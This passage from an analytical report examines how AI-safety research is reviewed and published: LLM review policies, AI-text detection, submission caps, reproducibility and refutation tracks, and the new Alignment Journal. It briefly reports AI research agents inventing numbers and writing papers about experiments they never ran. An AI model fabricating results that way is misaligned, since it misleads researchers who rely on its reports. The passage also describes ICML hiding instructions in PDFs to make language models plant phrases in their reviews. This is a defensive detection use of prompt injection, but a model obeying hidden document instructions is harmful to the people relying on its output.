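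The policies still changed reviewers' behaviour. Pangram, the AI-text detector that NeurIPS used on position papers, classified 58.8% of a sample of reviews of the reassigned papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for permissive-policy papers, a gap of about 22 percentage points. The published averages and spreads imply that the permissive policy changed a paper's score by between −0.02 and 0.05 points. If AI-written text caused the whole change, and affected only those 22% of reviews, its effect on each was between about −0.1 and 0.2 points (0.05/0.22 ≈ 0.23). A large average effect is therefore unlikely.

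The experiment would also have found no change in the average score if language models had raised the scores of polished, conventional papers and lowered those of unusual ones by the same amount. It did not test whether reviewers became better at finding errors.

To enforce the strict policy, ICML hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its output, then searched the reviews for those phrases. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference caught 398 reviewers who had submissions of their own and desk-rejected 497 papers as a result. The check flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the strict policy, far below the admitted rate of use, because it could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model that followed the instructions.

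NeurIPS has planned a more closely controlled test, the *AI reviewing experiment*, in which volunteers use a language model with either minimal or structured guidance. The organisers record every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which guidance the reviewer had.

### An interpretability workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which runs alongside ICML or NeurIPS, offers the most direct evidence on a part of safety research. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The chairs, who were specialists in the subject, could not make sense of some of the 2026 abstracts even after reading them three times.

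They ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram and, as NeurIPS had done, measured the percentage of passages it flagged. AI-written text had become more common in both submissions and reviews. In 2024, nearly all reviews seemed human-written. By 2026, half contained at least one flagged passage, and in 17% every passage was flagged.

Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of submissions, and papers by people who were first author of more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%. One person was first author of six. Both groups of papers had more AI-written text than average. Single-author papers account for roughly 180 of the 658 extra submissions between 2024 and 2026, so most of the growth came from teams.

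Human judgement and the detector's scores largely agreed. More than 90% of the papers that the workshop selected as spotlights had less than a quarter of their passages flagged, while rejected papers had the most AI-written text. The chairs personally checked every paper that automatic screens had flagged for an AI-written abstract or invented references, and desk-rejected 59. This was more cautious than the cut-off scores NeurIPS used for position papers.

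The reviews are more concerning because heavily AI-written papers received an average score of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. For the 24 of these papers where the chairs could compare both kinds of review, the AI-written reviews scored 1.38 points higher on average.

Twenty-four papers is a small sample, and reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those who let a model write their review may already be less expert or more lenient. If AI does cause the higher scores, the ICML result suggests that it does so only for certain papers. A direct test would have to randomise how each paper is reviewed and compare the effect on human-written and AI-written papers.

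Pangram also measures only how a text is written, so the workshop's figures show that AI-written papers did worse with reviewers, but not that using AI made the research worse.

### How authors and reviewers could adapt to each other

Liu's team built a mathematical model of what might happen if authors and reviewers both take shortcuts. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work that is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on easily checked signs of quality. Over time, both groups switch to whichever option rewards them more.

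Let y be the share of reviews that rely on cheap signs. In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1, safe work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of safe papers and 65% of exploratory ones, while quick reviewers do the reverse. The advantage of safe work to its author is then

(0.45 + 0.20y − 0.1) − (0.65 − 0.20y − 0.2) = 0.4y − 0.1.

If all reviewers are careful, exploratory work yields 0.45 and safe work 0.35. Once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, safe work yields more, even if most reviewers are still careful.

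Reviewers respond to authors in turn. Liu and colleagues assume that safe work is quick to produce and adds to the reviewing load, which makes reviewers more tempted to take shortcuts. If x is the share of authors doing safe work, the advantage of quick reviewing is 0.4x − 0.2, so reviewers prefer it once x passes one half. The community ends up with either exploratory work and careful review or safe work and quick review, depending on where it starts and whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

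Both outcomes have the same acceptance rate, 65%, so counting papers would not reveal which had occurred. In the example, an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and a safe one 0.6, so the value per submission is 0.65 in the careful community and 0.39 in the other, or 40% less. But Liu's team chose those values, and if safe papers had a value of 1.2, the second community would produce more value than the first.

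Once authors and reviewers have settled into the worse state, they have trouble leaving it, because a reviewer who is the only one to review carefully does extra work, and an author who is the only one to do exploratory research gets rejected more often. In the example, either guaranteeing careful review for more than 75% of submissions or paying careful reviewers more than 0.2 units would be enough to leave that state. A temporary payment can also work if it lasts until enough people have switched.

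None of these numbers are measurements. The studies that Liu and colleagues cite support parts of the mechanism:

- In a study of the AI Scientist, an early system for automated research, four of seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers.
- AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of them.
- Human judges of 139 Austrian grant proposals were more likely to choose those that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not.
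- In a test of research with hidden faults, detection was 53.7% accurate from the paper alone and 81.5% accurate with the records of how the work was done.

The first result is probably weak evidence about current research agents, and the second comes from a deliberate attempt to deceive. Neither shows what happens at a conference where people make the final decisions. The ICML survey supports the link between workload and shortcuts, but only through reviewers' own explanations. The model also depends on the reviewing load rising as authors produce more safe papers, and Liu's team acknowledge that this may not happen if each new author also reviews.

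### Would cheap papers intensify the race or end it?

If AI reduces the work needed to produce a paper, short projects could become even more attractive. In the earlier illustration, six four-month projects yielded about 3.5 accepted papers, compared with at most one from a two-year project. If AI halves the time for short projects and leaves the long one unchanged, the same researcher could finish twelve and publish about seven. When Liu's team let authors submit safe work twice as often, two safe papers were worth 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for one exploratory paper. Authors then preferred safe work even if every reviewer was careful.

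AI probably will not speed up all research equally. A model can attack a public chatbot thousands of times overnight, but a benchmark on teenagers' mental health still requires clinicians to meet, label answers and settle their disagreements. Safety work that depends on people could therefore become slower and more expensive relative to work that models can do.

AI also makes checks easier to run. Authors who once skipped an ablation, or stopped an attack after ten steps to save time, can now have an agent run the ablation or continue the attack. Whether they do depends on whether reviewers ask for these checks.

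On the other hand, paper counts could become less useful for judging candidates. A hiring committee that receives 50 applications, each listing 20 papers, learns little from the counts. It might read two or three papers by each candidate, ask what others had built on them, or rely more on references. That would weaken the incentive to produce many small results, but relying on references could favour people with famous supervisors.

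The evidence so far points more towards a continuing race. Acceptance rates are stable, so conferences have accepted more papers as submissions have grown. In the workshop, papers with little AI-written text still got better decisions from reviewers, so an acceptance still carried some information. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report in the Chinese technology press, says that Chinese researchers did not submit less to IJCAI, a large AI conference, after the China Computer Federation lowered the conference's ranking. This suggests that lowering the official value of a publication does not quickly reduce the supply of papers, though it is only one case and submissions might have grown faster without the downgrade.

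### Caps, fees and reviewing duties

Single-author submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) rose thirteenfold in one year, and the journal responded by announcing a yearly limit on submissions per author. Papers with more authors count less toward each author's limit. An author may submit two papers a year if they are all single-author, or nine if they all have nine authors. Active reviewers and editors get double the limit.

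If a single-author paper uses half of the allowance and a nine-author paper uses a ninth, a researcher could submit one paper alone and four with eight colleagues (1/2 + 4/9 ≈ 0.94), but not five. This limit would stop one person from submitting a dozen generated papers. It would have little effect on the choice between short and long projects, because a lone author could still submit four papers in two years instead of one long project. Authors can also get around the limit by adding colleagues who did little work or by sending the extra papers elsewhere.

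A stricter cap of one first-author paper per person would have removed between 76 and 126 of the workshop's 801 submissions in 2026, or 9% to 16%. About 152 of the submissions came from people who were first author of at least two. If nobody was first author of more than six, there were between 26 and 76 such people. Submissions had grown by 150% since the previous edition, so most of that growth would have remained under the cap.

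In 2026, NeurIPS also limited each person to organising two workshop proposals and each proposal to eight organisers. NeurIPS (2026) found only five breaches, but received 477 proposals, significantly more than the year before. It invited 1,021 people to review them and recruited 353. The limits were easy to enforce, but nobody can tell how many proposals they prevented, because nobody knows how many would have arrived without them.

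A submission fee would discourage weak papers more than strong ones. If a conference charges $100 per submission, a paper with a 5% chance of acceptance costs its authors $2,000 in fees for each expected acceptance, while a paper with a 51% chance costs about $200. The conference would need waivers, because $100 could deter a student without a grant but not a company. There is less evidence on fees than on caps, and this arithmetic does not show how authors would respond.

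Conferences already require authors to review papers in return for submitting their own. At NeurIPS in 2025, 11 papers lost their place because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. But by ICLR's count, about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer.

Arbuzov's team proposes changing how conferences review papers without restricting submissions. Every submission would name one of its authors as a reviewer, so the number of reviewers should keep pace with the number of papers. The proposal would not ensure that reviewers have enough expertise, because an author who cannot explain their own AI-written paper is unlikely to judge someone else's well.

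The workshop's chairs instead suggested putting authors' reputations at stake by publishing the names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones. ICLR already does this, and its submissions still rose by 68% in 2026. Some authors also avoid conferences that publish rejected papers.

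## 2025–2026: Credit for negative results, replications and refutations

AI agents have made it easier to rerun an experiment or extend an attack, but researchers who find that a published method fails still have to get that finding published. NeurIPS asks for "new and original research" in its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). A replication, which repeats a published study to see whether the result holds, usually offers no new design, dataset or record score. The organisers of a yearly reproducibility challenge acknowledge in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such work.

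### Failures that nobody reads about

Suppose twenty groups test a worthless monitor for deceptive AI, and each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one group gets one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one group does and only that group publishes, readers see its success and none of the 19 failures. The false result could persuade a company to give a dangerous model more freedom, whereas a false claim that an algorithm is fast mostly wastes computing time.

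*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) gathers evidence of this filtering from several fields. The case closest to safety research is a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline. That leaves about 16 articles whose claims did not rely on one.

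Some null results go unpublished because researchers never submit them. Lee also cites a study of social science experiments funded by the American government, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Some probably expected a rejection, and others may have preferred to work on something else. A new conference track can publish negative results only if researchers write them up.

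*Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI governance experts know less about the limits of AI when researchers seldom publish negative results. AI research agents may have a similar problem, because they learn from a literature in which most experiments succeed. Lee proposes testing whether language models overestimate the chance of success by giving them the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials. Nobody has yet shown that publishing more failures would correct such a bias, although adding failed chemical reactions to one model's training improved its predictions.

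### Reviewing the plan before the result

Psychologists have tried to keep a study's results from determining whether it is published by using Registered Reports. Reviewers judge the question and method before the experiment, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the outcome. Preregistration is a looser version, in which researchers file their plan in advance so that readers can check for later changes. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, while 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. The format probably explains only part of this gap, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

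Machine learning researchers have tried both preregistration and workshops for negative results on a small scale. Workshops on preregistration at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed proposals before the authors had run the experiments. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops, which also began at NeurIPS in 2020, invited papers on well-motivated ideas that had not worked. They gave negative results an audience, but a workshop paper usually counts for less than a main-track paper in job applications.

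Preregistration could help in testing defences against attack, because reviewers could ask for stronger attacks before anyone knew the results. Authors would then have less reason to resist than in ordinary review, where such a request threatens a good result they already have. The plan would have to fix the threat model and the computing budget but leave the choice of attacks open within those limits, because an adaptive attacker has to respond to what each attempt reveals. Two rounds of review with an experiment in between would also be hard to fit into a conference that needs about four months for one round.

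### The reproducibility challenge

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018, when the computer scientist Joelle Pineau invited people to pick a published paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. It was popular as a teaching exercise, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. The organisers found that the best reports tested particular claims in new settings and described where they held, rather than just labelling a paper reproducible or not.

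The organisers gradually improved the reward to attract more serious work. Early reports appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproducibility studies. From 2023 the challenge published through TMLR, a journal with more prestige in machine learning, and in 2025 it held its own conference at Princeton. In 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes as an experiment.

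Authors can present a study at NeurIPS only after TMLR has accepted it, with minor revisions at most. The challenge's committee then checks mainly whether it fits the track. Confirmations, partial failures and complete failures are all welcome. The papers are published in TMLR, not in the NeurIPS proceedings, so authors get a poster or talk at the conference but no NeurIPS paper to list in a job application. As written, the call covers only claims published since 2025, which excludes replications of many safety methods that people may still use, including the unlearning methods of 2024.

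In November 2026, NeurIPS announced the 16 papers accepted to its reproducibility track, and their authors will present them in Sydney on 10 December. If the main track accepts a quarter of its roughly 30,700 submissions, it will have about 480 times as many papers.

Some of the 16 bear on safety, judging by the titles that MLRC (2026) lists:

- Four are about interpretability, including one on sparse autoencoders for a model that links images and text.
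- Four are about fairness or bias, which many researchers would class as AI ethics.
- One re-examines a defence that is meant to stop people from maliciously editing photographs of someone's face.
- One tests the reliability of AI agents that use websites.

None of the titles mentions jailbreaks, unlearning, deception or loss of control. The Amsterdam course may have influenced the mix of topics, since it covers fairness and transparency. Two of the original papers, one on interpretability and one on fairness, each had two separate replications. Having two helps check those papers but leaves even fewer places for replications of others.

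The challenge cannot show what share of published AI safety claims would replicate, because participants re-test only a few methods and choose the ones they find interesting. Researchers in other fields have tried to measure this share. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a project in which about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated, and another in which researchers reproduced 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies.

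Coding agents may make it possible to replicate many more papers. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to have an agent try to reproduce an ICML paper and to publish a log of its experiments, simplifications and failures, which an automated judge checked. The organisers offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, or at most $15,000 in total. Twenty dollars can pay for rerunning a small evaluation but not for training a large model. The challenge gave its Best Paper Award to one of its own papers, an audit by AI agents of the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

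### A proposed track for refutations

Repeating an experiment does not expose a mistake built into it. Rerunning the original code for the image defence Sabre, for example, would only have reproduced its mistaken score. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) called for a track that would cover such mistakes by accepting papers that challenge an assumption, method or interpretation, even if the original numbers are reproducible.

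Their main case studies are prominent papers that other researchers later disputed:

| Original claim | Later objection |
|---|---|
| Condensing a dataset protects people's privacy (ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper) | Tests found no more privacy than a naive baseline gave, and the proof assumed more than it proved |
| A new training method comes with proofs that it works without hand-set step sizes (ICML 2023 Outstanding Paper) | The core result was eight years old |
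| Networks that learn to track their position develop brain-like representations on their own (*Nature* and two NeurIPS spotlights) | The researchers had built the representations in through subtle design choices |
| Models that train on AI-generated data rapidly get worse (*Nature* and several conference papers) | This assumes that developers discard all their older, real data |
| An exact formula gives how far "best-of-n" selection changes a model's behaviour (OpenAI) | The formula gives only an upper limit |

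The last case matters for alignment. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so selecting too hard for its preferences can make answers worse. Researchers studying this effect needed to know how far the selected answers differ from the original ones, and OpenAI's formula gave the difference as

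ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 2 this is 0.193. Now suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability ½. With two tries, it produces the better one at least once with probability ¾, so the true difference, in the same measure, is

¾ ln(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ ln(¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.131.

The formula overstates the change by nearly half in this small example. The error would be much smaller for a model with a great many possible answers, none of them very likely. Schaeffer's team knew of no one who had checked whether the correct calculation changes the original studies' results.

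These cases show that prizewinning work can contain errors, but they don't show how common those errors are. In three of the five cases, the proposal's authors had written the objections themselves. Schaeffer's team acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about what happens to critiques.

Their anecdotes suggest that critics often choose an informal outlet. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but posted this on Twitter instead of writing a paper, believing that the field would not value one. The journal *Distill* published a critique of an influential paper on adversarial examples, which has received 2% as many citations as the original. That is weak evidence of neglect, since people also cite the original for reasons unrelated to the disputed claim. Unlike journals, conferences also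 lack permanent editors who can attach a correction or force a retraction.

Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim and helps the field improve. They would also consider how influential the criticised work is. The criticised paper's authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper so that readers of one can find the other. Review might not be anonymous, because a critic may need to cite public exchanges with the original authors. Schaeffer's team suggest starting with a pilot.

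### Is a separate track necessary?

Main tracks already publish some refutations, as the histories of image defences and sparse autoencoders show. A 2021 critique of more than 16 high-profile deep reinforcement learning papers won an award. Schaeffer's team reply that some of those papers were by then six years old, and that reviewers are often either indifferent to the criticised work or connected with it. They cite one author who had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers even at TMLR, which explicitly invites reproducibility studies.

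Their reply is more convincing for small refutations than for large ones. A student who defeats one defence has a much less striking paper than a team that defeats thirteen, although anyone relying on that defence needs the result just as much. But the proposal also favours critiques that change widely held beliefs, so the student might do no better under it.

A track for criticism could attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed rules exclude disputes over minor details or credit, and require critics to write about the research rather than the researchers. Schaeffer's team argue that the problem is worse now, because disputes on social media can turn personal and a critic's follower count may matter more than the evidence.

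Refutations can also be wrong. Researchers who attacked an image defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer's team therefore suggest several rounds of exchange between critics, authors and reviewers. This would make critiques more reliable but take time from expert reviewers, who are already scarce. It might suit a journal better than a conference with a fixed date.

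Proponents of the track want NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR to host it mainly because existing venues, such as the reproducibility challenge, are respected but less well known. They point to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track as a precedent for giving neglected work its own standards. However, a prestigious venue would not help with claims too vague to test. Nicholas Carlini complained that the inventors of InstaHide, a privacy method, called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could write a paper that broke it. A claim that a model is "aligned" can also be untestable if the term is left undefined.

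NeurIPS offered authors no track for refutations in 2026, but the reproducibility track partly serves that purpose. Schaeffer's team had written a critique of min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word, as a sample submission for their proposal. ICLR had selected the min-p paper for a talk in 2025. The critique is now one of the 16 reproducibility papers and won an Outstanding Paper Award.

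### Five kinds of main-track paper

NeurIPS also made room for negative results in its main track. From 2026, authors there must choose one of five contribution types, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers how to read the usual criteria for each:

| Type | Main contribution | What reviewers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything that fits no other type | Sound work that adds to knowledge, which may come from testing existing methods |
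| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Correct arguments and reasonable assumptions, with no need for experiments |
| Use-Inspired | Work designed for a particular real-world need | A need that exists outside the conference, suitable data, and comparison with the methods people already use |
| Concept and Feasibility | A highly novel idea that one paper cannot fully validate | Strong support for the claims and the potential to change the field |
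| Negative Results | Understanding why something does not hold | A deeper analysis of the failure, an important question and a surprising answer |

All five types use the same review form, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission. Safety research could fit several types. A proof that a monitoring scheme works under stated conditions would be Theory, and a system that helps hospital staff catch a chatbot's dangerous advice could be Use-Inspired. A plan for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors might be Concept and Feasibility, since no one could test it fully on current models.

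The guidelines set a high bar for significance and originality for both Concept and Feasibility and Negative Results submissions. For Concept and Feasibility, this could discourage the risky work the type is meant to attract, because authors must present a "highly novel" idea, and evaluators in the medical grant experiment gave the most novel proposals the lowest scores. Authors also need strong support for an idea that, by definition, they cannot fully test.

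NeurIPS requires a paper of the Negative Results type to contradict a popular belief. It would consider it unoriginal to show that a straight line cannot separate two groups whose boundary is curved, because this is true and important but surprises nobody. The announcement of the types cites two well-known papers as models (NeurIPS, 2026). One proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold together. The other showed that the standard explanations of why simple models work on new data do not account for neural networks.

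There is good reason to be selective about negative results. Experiments fail all the time, often because of a programming error or a badly chosen setting, and readers can learn little from a failure with an unknown cause. Lee wants far more failures published but warns against a flood of careless reports. Lee separates flawed experiments from sound ones with a negative outcome, and from cases where nobody can tell which happened. The NeurIPS requirement for deeper analysis keeps out many of the flawed experiments and unclear cases.

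The requirement for surprise fits safety research badly. So many jailbreak defences have failed against adaptive attacks that another failure would not surprise experts, though it might greatly surprise a company using that defence. A second team that confirmed the failure would have an even less original result, although the confirmation could settle whether the company should stop relying on the defence. By this standard, the better known a weakness becomes among researchers, the less credit they get for showing that a particular product has it.

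Authors can partly avoid the problem by choosing another paper type. The guidelines set no special standard for General papers, which may also evaluate existing methods. A researcher who has found that a popular safety technique fails might therefore have a better chance by submitting the work as a General paper. NeurIPS advises authors to choose General if none of the other types seems right.

NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance counts by contribution type. When it does, the count for Negative Results will probably be lower than the number of negative results submitted, because some authors will have chosen General and others will have sent failed evaluations to the Evaluations and Datasets track. A low acceptance rate for the type would also be hard to interpret, because authors with the strongest negative results may be the most able to present them as something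 else.

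## 2026: The Alignment Journal and other venues outside the conference cycle

Missing a conference deadline by a week can delay a paper by months. Suppose a student has built a monitor for deceptive AI and wants to spend two weeks testing it against a stronger attack. The deadline is next week and the next suitable conference's deadline is four months later, so running the test first would delay submission by four months. With a journal that takes papers all year, the delay would be only two weeks, and the student would have much less reason to skip the test.

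A journal can also ask for changes and send the revised paper back to the same reviewers. A paper that one conference rejects usually goes to new reviewers at the next, who may dislike something the first group praised. If a paper goes through about 2.3 rounds with three reviewers each, roughly seven people read it from scratch. At a journal, the same three people might read it twice, and the authors know which objections they have to answer.

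The Reinforcement Learning Journal publishes the papers of a yearly conference on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. All the papers used to be due on one date, but in October 2026 the journal began accepting them throughout the year (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026). Its editors explained that finding reviewers for every paper at once had meant choosing people who were available but not necessarily experts. They also had to announce all decisions together, even if a review was missing or a paper needed more discussion. Authors who get a paper accepted by about May 2027 will still present it at that year's conference.

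Rolling submission does not remove the incentive to do many short projects. A hiring committee that counts papers will still favor a candidate with six short projects over one with a single long project.

### A journal that does not ask for novelty

TMLR, founded in 2022, accepts a paper if its evidence supports its claims and some of the journal's readers would find it interesting. The paper doesn't need a new method or an obviously important result. For example, a careful test showing that an old jailbreak defence fails could be accepted even if nobody finds the failure surprising. NeurIPS, by contrast, asks for surprising results in its Negative Results papers. In August 2026, TMLR announced that it would put more emphasis on clear writing.

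Since July 2026, TMLR has been trying out AI reviews. Each submission gets one alongside the usual human reviews, and it assesses only whether the work is sound. That limit is consistent with the results of a larger trial at AAAI, where 22,977 submissions received an AI review. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for theoretical safety research, summarised those results while planning its own use of AI. Respondents to AAAI's survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest gaps in spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that an AI review had changed their evaluation.

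TMLR judges papers only on soundness and interest, but it still received so many submissions that it set yearly limits on authors. In September 2026, TMLR reported that one of its editors-in-chief had taken ten papers likely to be desk-rejected and asked their authors to talk about them. Most could not explain their papers, even at a basic level. The editors already doubted these ten papers, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general.

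The editors announced three further changes in TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), all starting in January 2027:

- Authors will describe how each paper fits their broader research plans, and TMLR will publish the statement when it reveals their names.
- TMLR will expect much more ambitious projects than it did one or two years ago, because AI lets people do more with the same effort.
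- Some authors will have to pass through an automated interview about their paper before it goes to reviewers.

The interviews should be little trouble for honest authors. The demand for ambition is riskier because it brings back some of the judgement about importance that TMLR had left out. A team that checks one safety method thoroughly could look unambitious next to a team whose AI agents checked fifty. This also affects replications, because the NeurIPS reproducibility track relies on TMLR's decisions. The statement of research plans might encourage people to pursue one question for several years, but anyone can write a grand plan quickly.

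Computational linguists have a longer-running alternative to separate reviewing at each conference. ACL Rolling Review evaluates papers, and conferences then choose from them, much as Bengio proposed in 2020. But it still has too few reviewers. In May 2026 it received about 17,000 submissions, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Starting in October, its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) therefore limits the number of papers reviewed to what reviewers can handle. Each submission has to come with a qualified reviewer or chair, and those without one enter a lottery for any spare places.

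### Journal papers at a conference

Publishing in a journal does not give authors the audience that a conference does. The NeurIPS Journal Track lets them present papers that a journal has already accepted (NeurIPS, 2026). The 2026 track has 88 papers: 64 from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. If the main track accepts a quarter of its submissions, it will have nearly 90 times as many papers.

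Judging by their titles, at least five of the 64 TMLR papers bear on safety. Two are about detecting poisoned training data or malicious prompts, one about recognising unfamiliar inputs, and one about interpretability. The fifth, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, went online in October 2023, so its authors will present it at NeurIPS more than three years later. The track gives papers more attention but does not speed up publication.

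The evidence on how much a TMLR paper helps in a job application is indirect, and it doesn't show whether a hiring committee would rank such a paper equal to one from NeurIPS. NeurIPS says the Journal Track is meant to increase visibility and discussion, which suggests that journal papers otherwise get less of both. But the organisers of the reproducibility challenge moved to TMLR partly for its prestige, and single-author submissions have risen thirteenfold, which suggests that authors see some value in publishing there.

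### The ILIAD proceedings

The Alignment Journal grew out of a smaller experiment by the organisers of ILIAD, a conference on alignment research. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, in Berkeley in 2024. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) reports that publishing nine papers from that conference took more than eight months, twice as long as review at NeurIPS. The organisers had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, and many reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers were also inexperienced and had other priorities. They thought the process should take two months at most.

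For the 2025 conference, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing a public summary of the reviews. This came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference. The organisers said they could not easily separate the effect of payment from that of the approaching conference. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants.

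Asked whether they would consider a paper that collected existing definitions of "agent", they said they would love to see one. They wanted to know whether at least a few researchers would find it much more useful than what already existed, rather than whether it was new enough to publish.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The Alignment Journal's founders think machine learning conferences emphasise short-term capabilities over conceptual understanding. They want to publish foundational work that does not improve any benchmark score. The journal asks for claims, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument, that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It welcomes experiments that test such claims.

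A paper must be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It does not have to be novel in the strict sense. The rules for particular kinds of work are narrower than the journal's name suggests:

| Kind of work | Policy at launch |
|---|---|
| Impossibility theorems and counterexamples | Welcome |
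| Refutations of published results | Welcome |
| Attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason | Welcome |
| Replications of experiments | Not yet planned |
| Benchmarks and datasets | Desk rejection |
| Tests of what models can do or tend to do | Desk rejection without a theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Attacks and defences | Desk rejection if they do not engage with theory |
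| Interpretability findings | Desk rejection without a formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Governance, ethics and social effects of AI | Review unlikely for now |

When they announced the journal, the founders said they were leaving out replications to keep its initial scope tight and theoretical. One of them also thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but was willing to let the editors decide. The history of image defences suggests that the field needs both refutations and replications. A refutation can show that a threat model makes no sense, but often someone first has to rerun the code and find, for example, that the attack used to test a defence stopped after only ten steps.

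The journal would also turn away most tests for weapons and hacking abilities, which the experts in O'Brien's survey ranked far above theories of deep learning. But they were judging what extra money could achieve in two years, and foundational work usually takes longer to show results. Benchmark papers already have a NeurIPS track, while universities publish very little on agent foundations. Starting with theory is therefore sensible, provided nobody expects the journal to fill the other gaps.

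Eight senior editors decide what to publish. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents, and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the position paper on gradual disempowerment. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run the journal's operations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled donor fund, paid for the first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research.

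### Paying reviewers by the page

In its plans from April 2026, the Alignment Journal expected to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. It gave one possible schedule, which in dollars comes to

payment = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a.

Here p is the number of pages, q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, w is the number of weeks left before a four-week deadline, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public summary. A reviewer who reviews a 20-page paper one week early earns $600 for an ordinary review. An excellent review two weeks early, with the summary, earns $1,500.

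For a 20-page paper, the schedule pays more for quality than for speed. An excellent review on the last day earns $1,000, and an ordinary one two weeks early earns $700. But for a five-page paper both earn $400, and an ordinary review three weeks early earns $500, more than an excellent one on the last day. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem, because the journal can measure speed exactly while an editor has to judge quality. A smaller speed bonus for short papers would fix this case.

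The founders consider an average of $3,000 per paper reasonable, because they estimate that producing a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. They may be right for a small journal, but $3,000 for each of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 would come to about $92 million.

The journal's founders name several risks of paying reviewers. Reviewers may argue with editors about whether a review was excellent, and editors may favour friends. Other academics may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers cannot legally accept payment, including many government employees and foreign students on education visas. The founders plan to let reviewers give the money to a nonprofit instead, but admit that this is a weaker incentive. They are prepared to change the payments or drop them.

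The founders also warned that the journal could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming one more place to compete for status.

### Saying more than "accepted"

Reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper, but by default the journal publishes their names if it accepts the paper. One reviewer also writes a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's contribution, weaknesses and likely readers. The authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewer can't agree on the wording. The ILIAD organisers had expected such disputes in 2025 but saw very few.

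One ILIAD reviewer described a result about random neural networks as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" and then explained why it was useful. That phrase could easily lead to rejection at a large conference, but readers of a reviewer abstract can use it to judge what to expect. Another reviewer warned that a decision theory paper relied on strong assumptions and might disappoint readers looking for surprising theorems.

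Naming reviewers gives them credit and a reason to be careful, but only for papers the journal accepts. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper and remain anonymous.

The journal also plans to use AI to save staff time. Language models will suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields and look for errors that an editor can quickly confirm. If these checks prove reliable, the software might later return faulty papers to their authors before an editor sees them. Reviewers may see a specialised AI report, which costs about $30, but only after writing their own, so that it does not steer their opinion. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely. Editors will read more closely when text looks AI-written, whereas the NeurIPS position track used such text as grounds for rejection.

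### The first submissions

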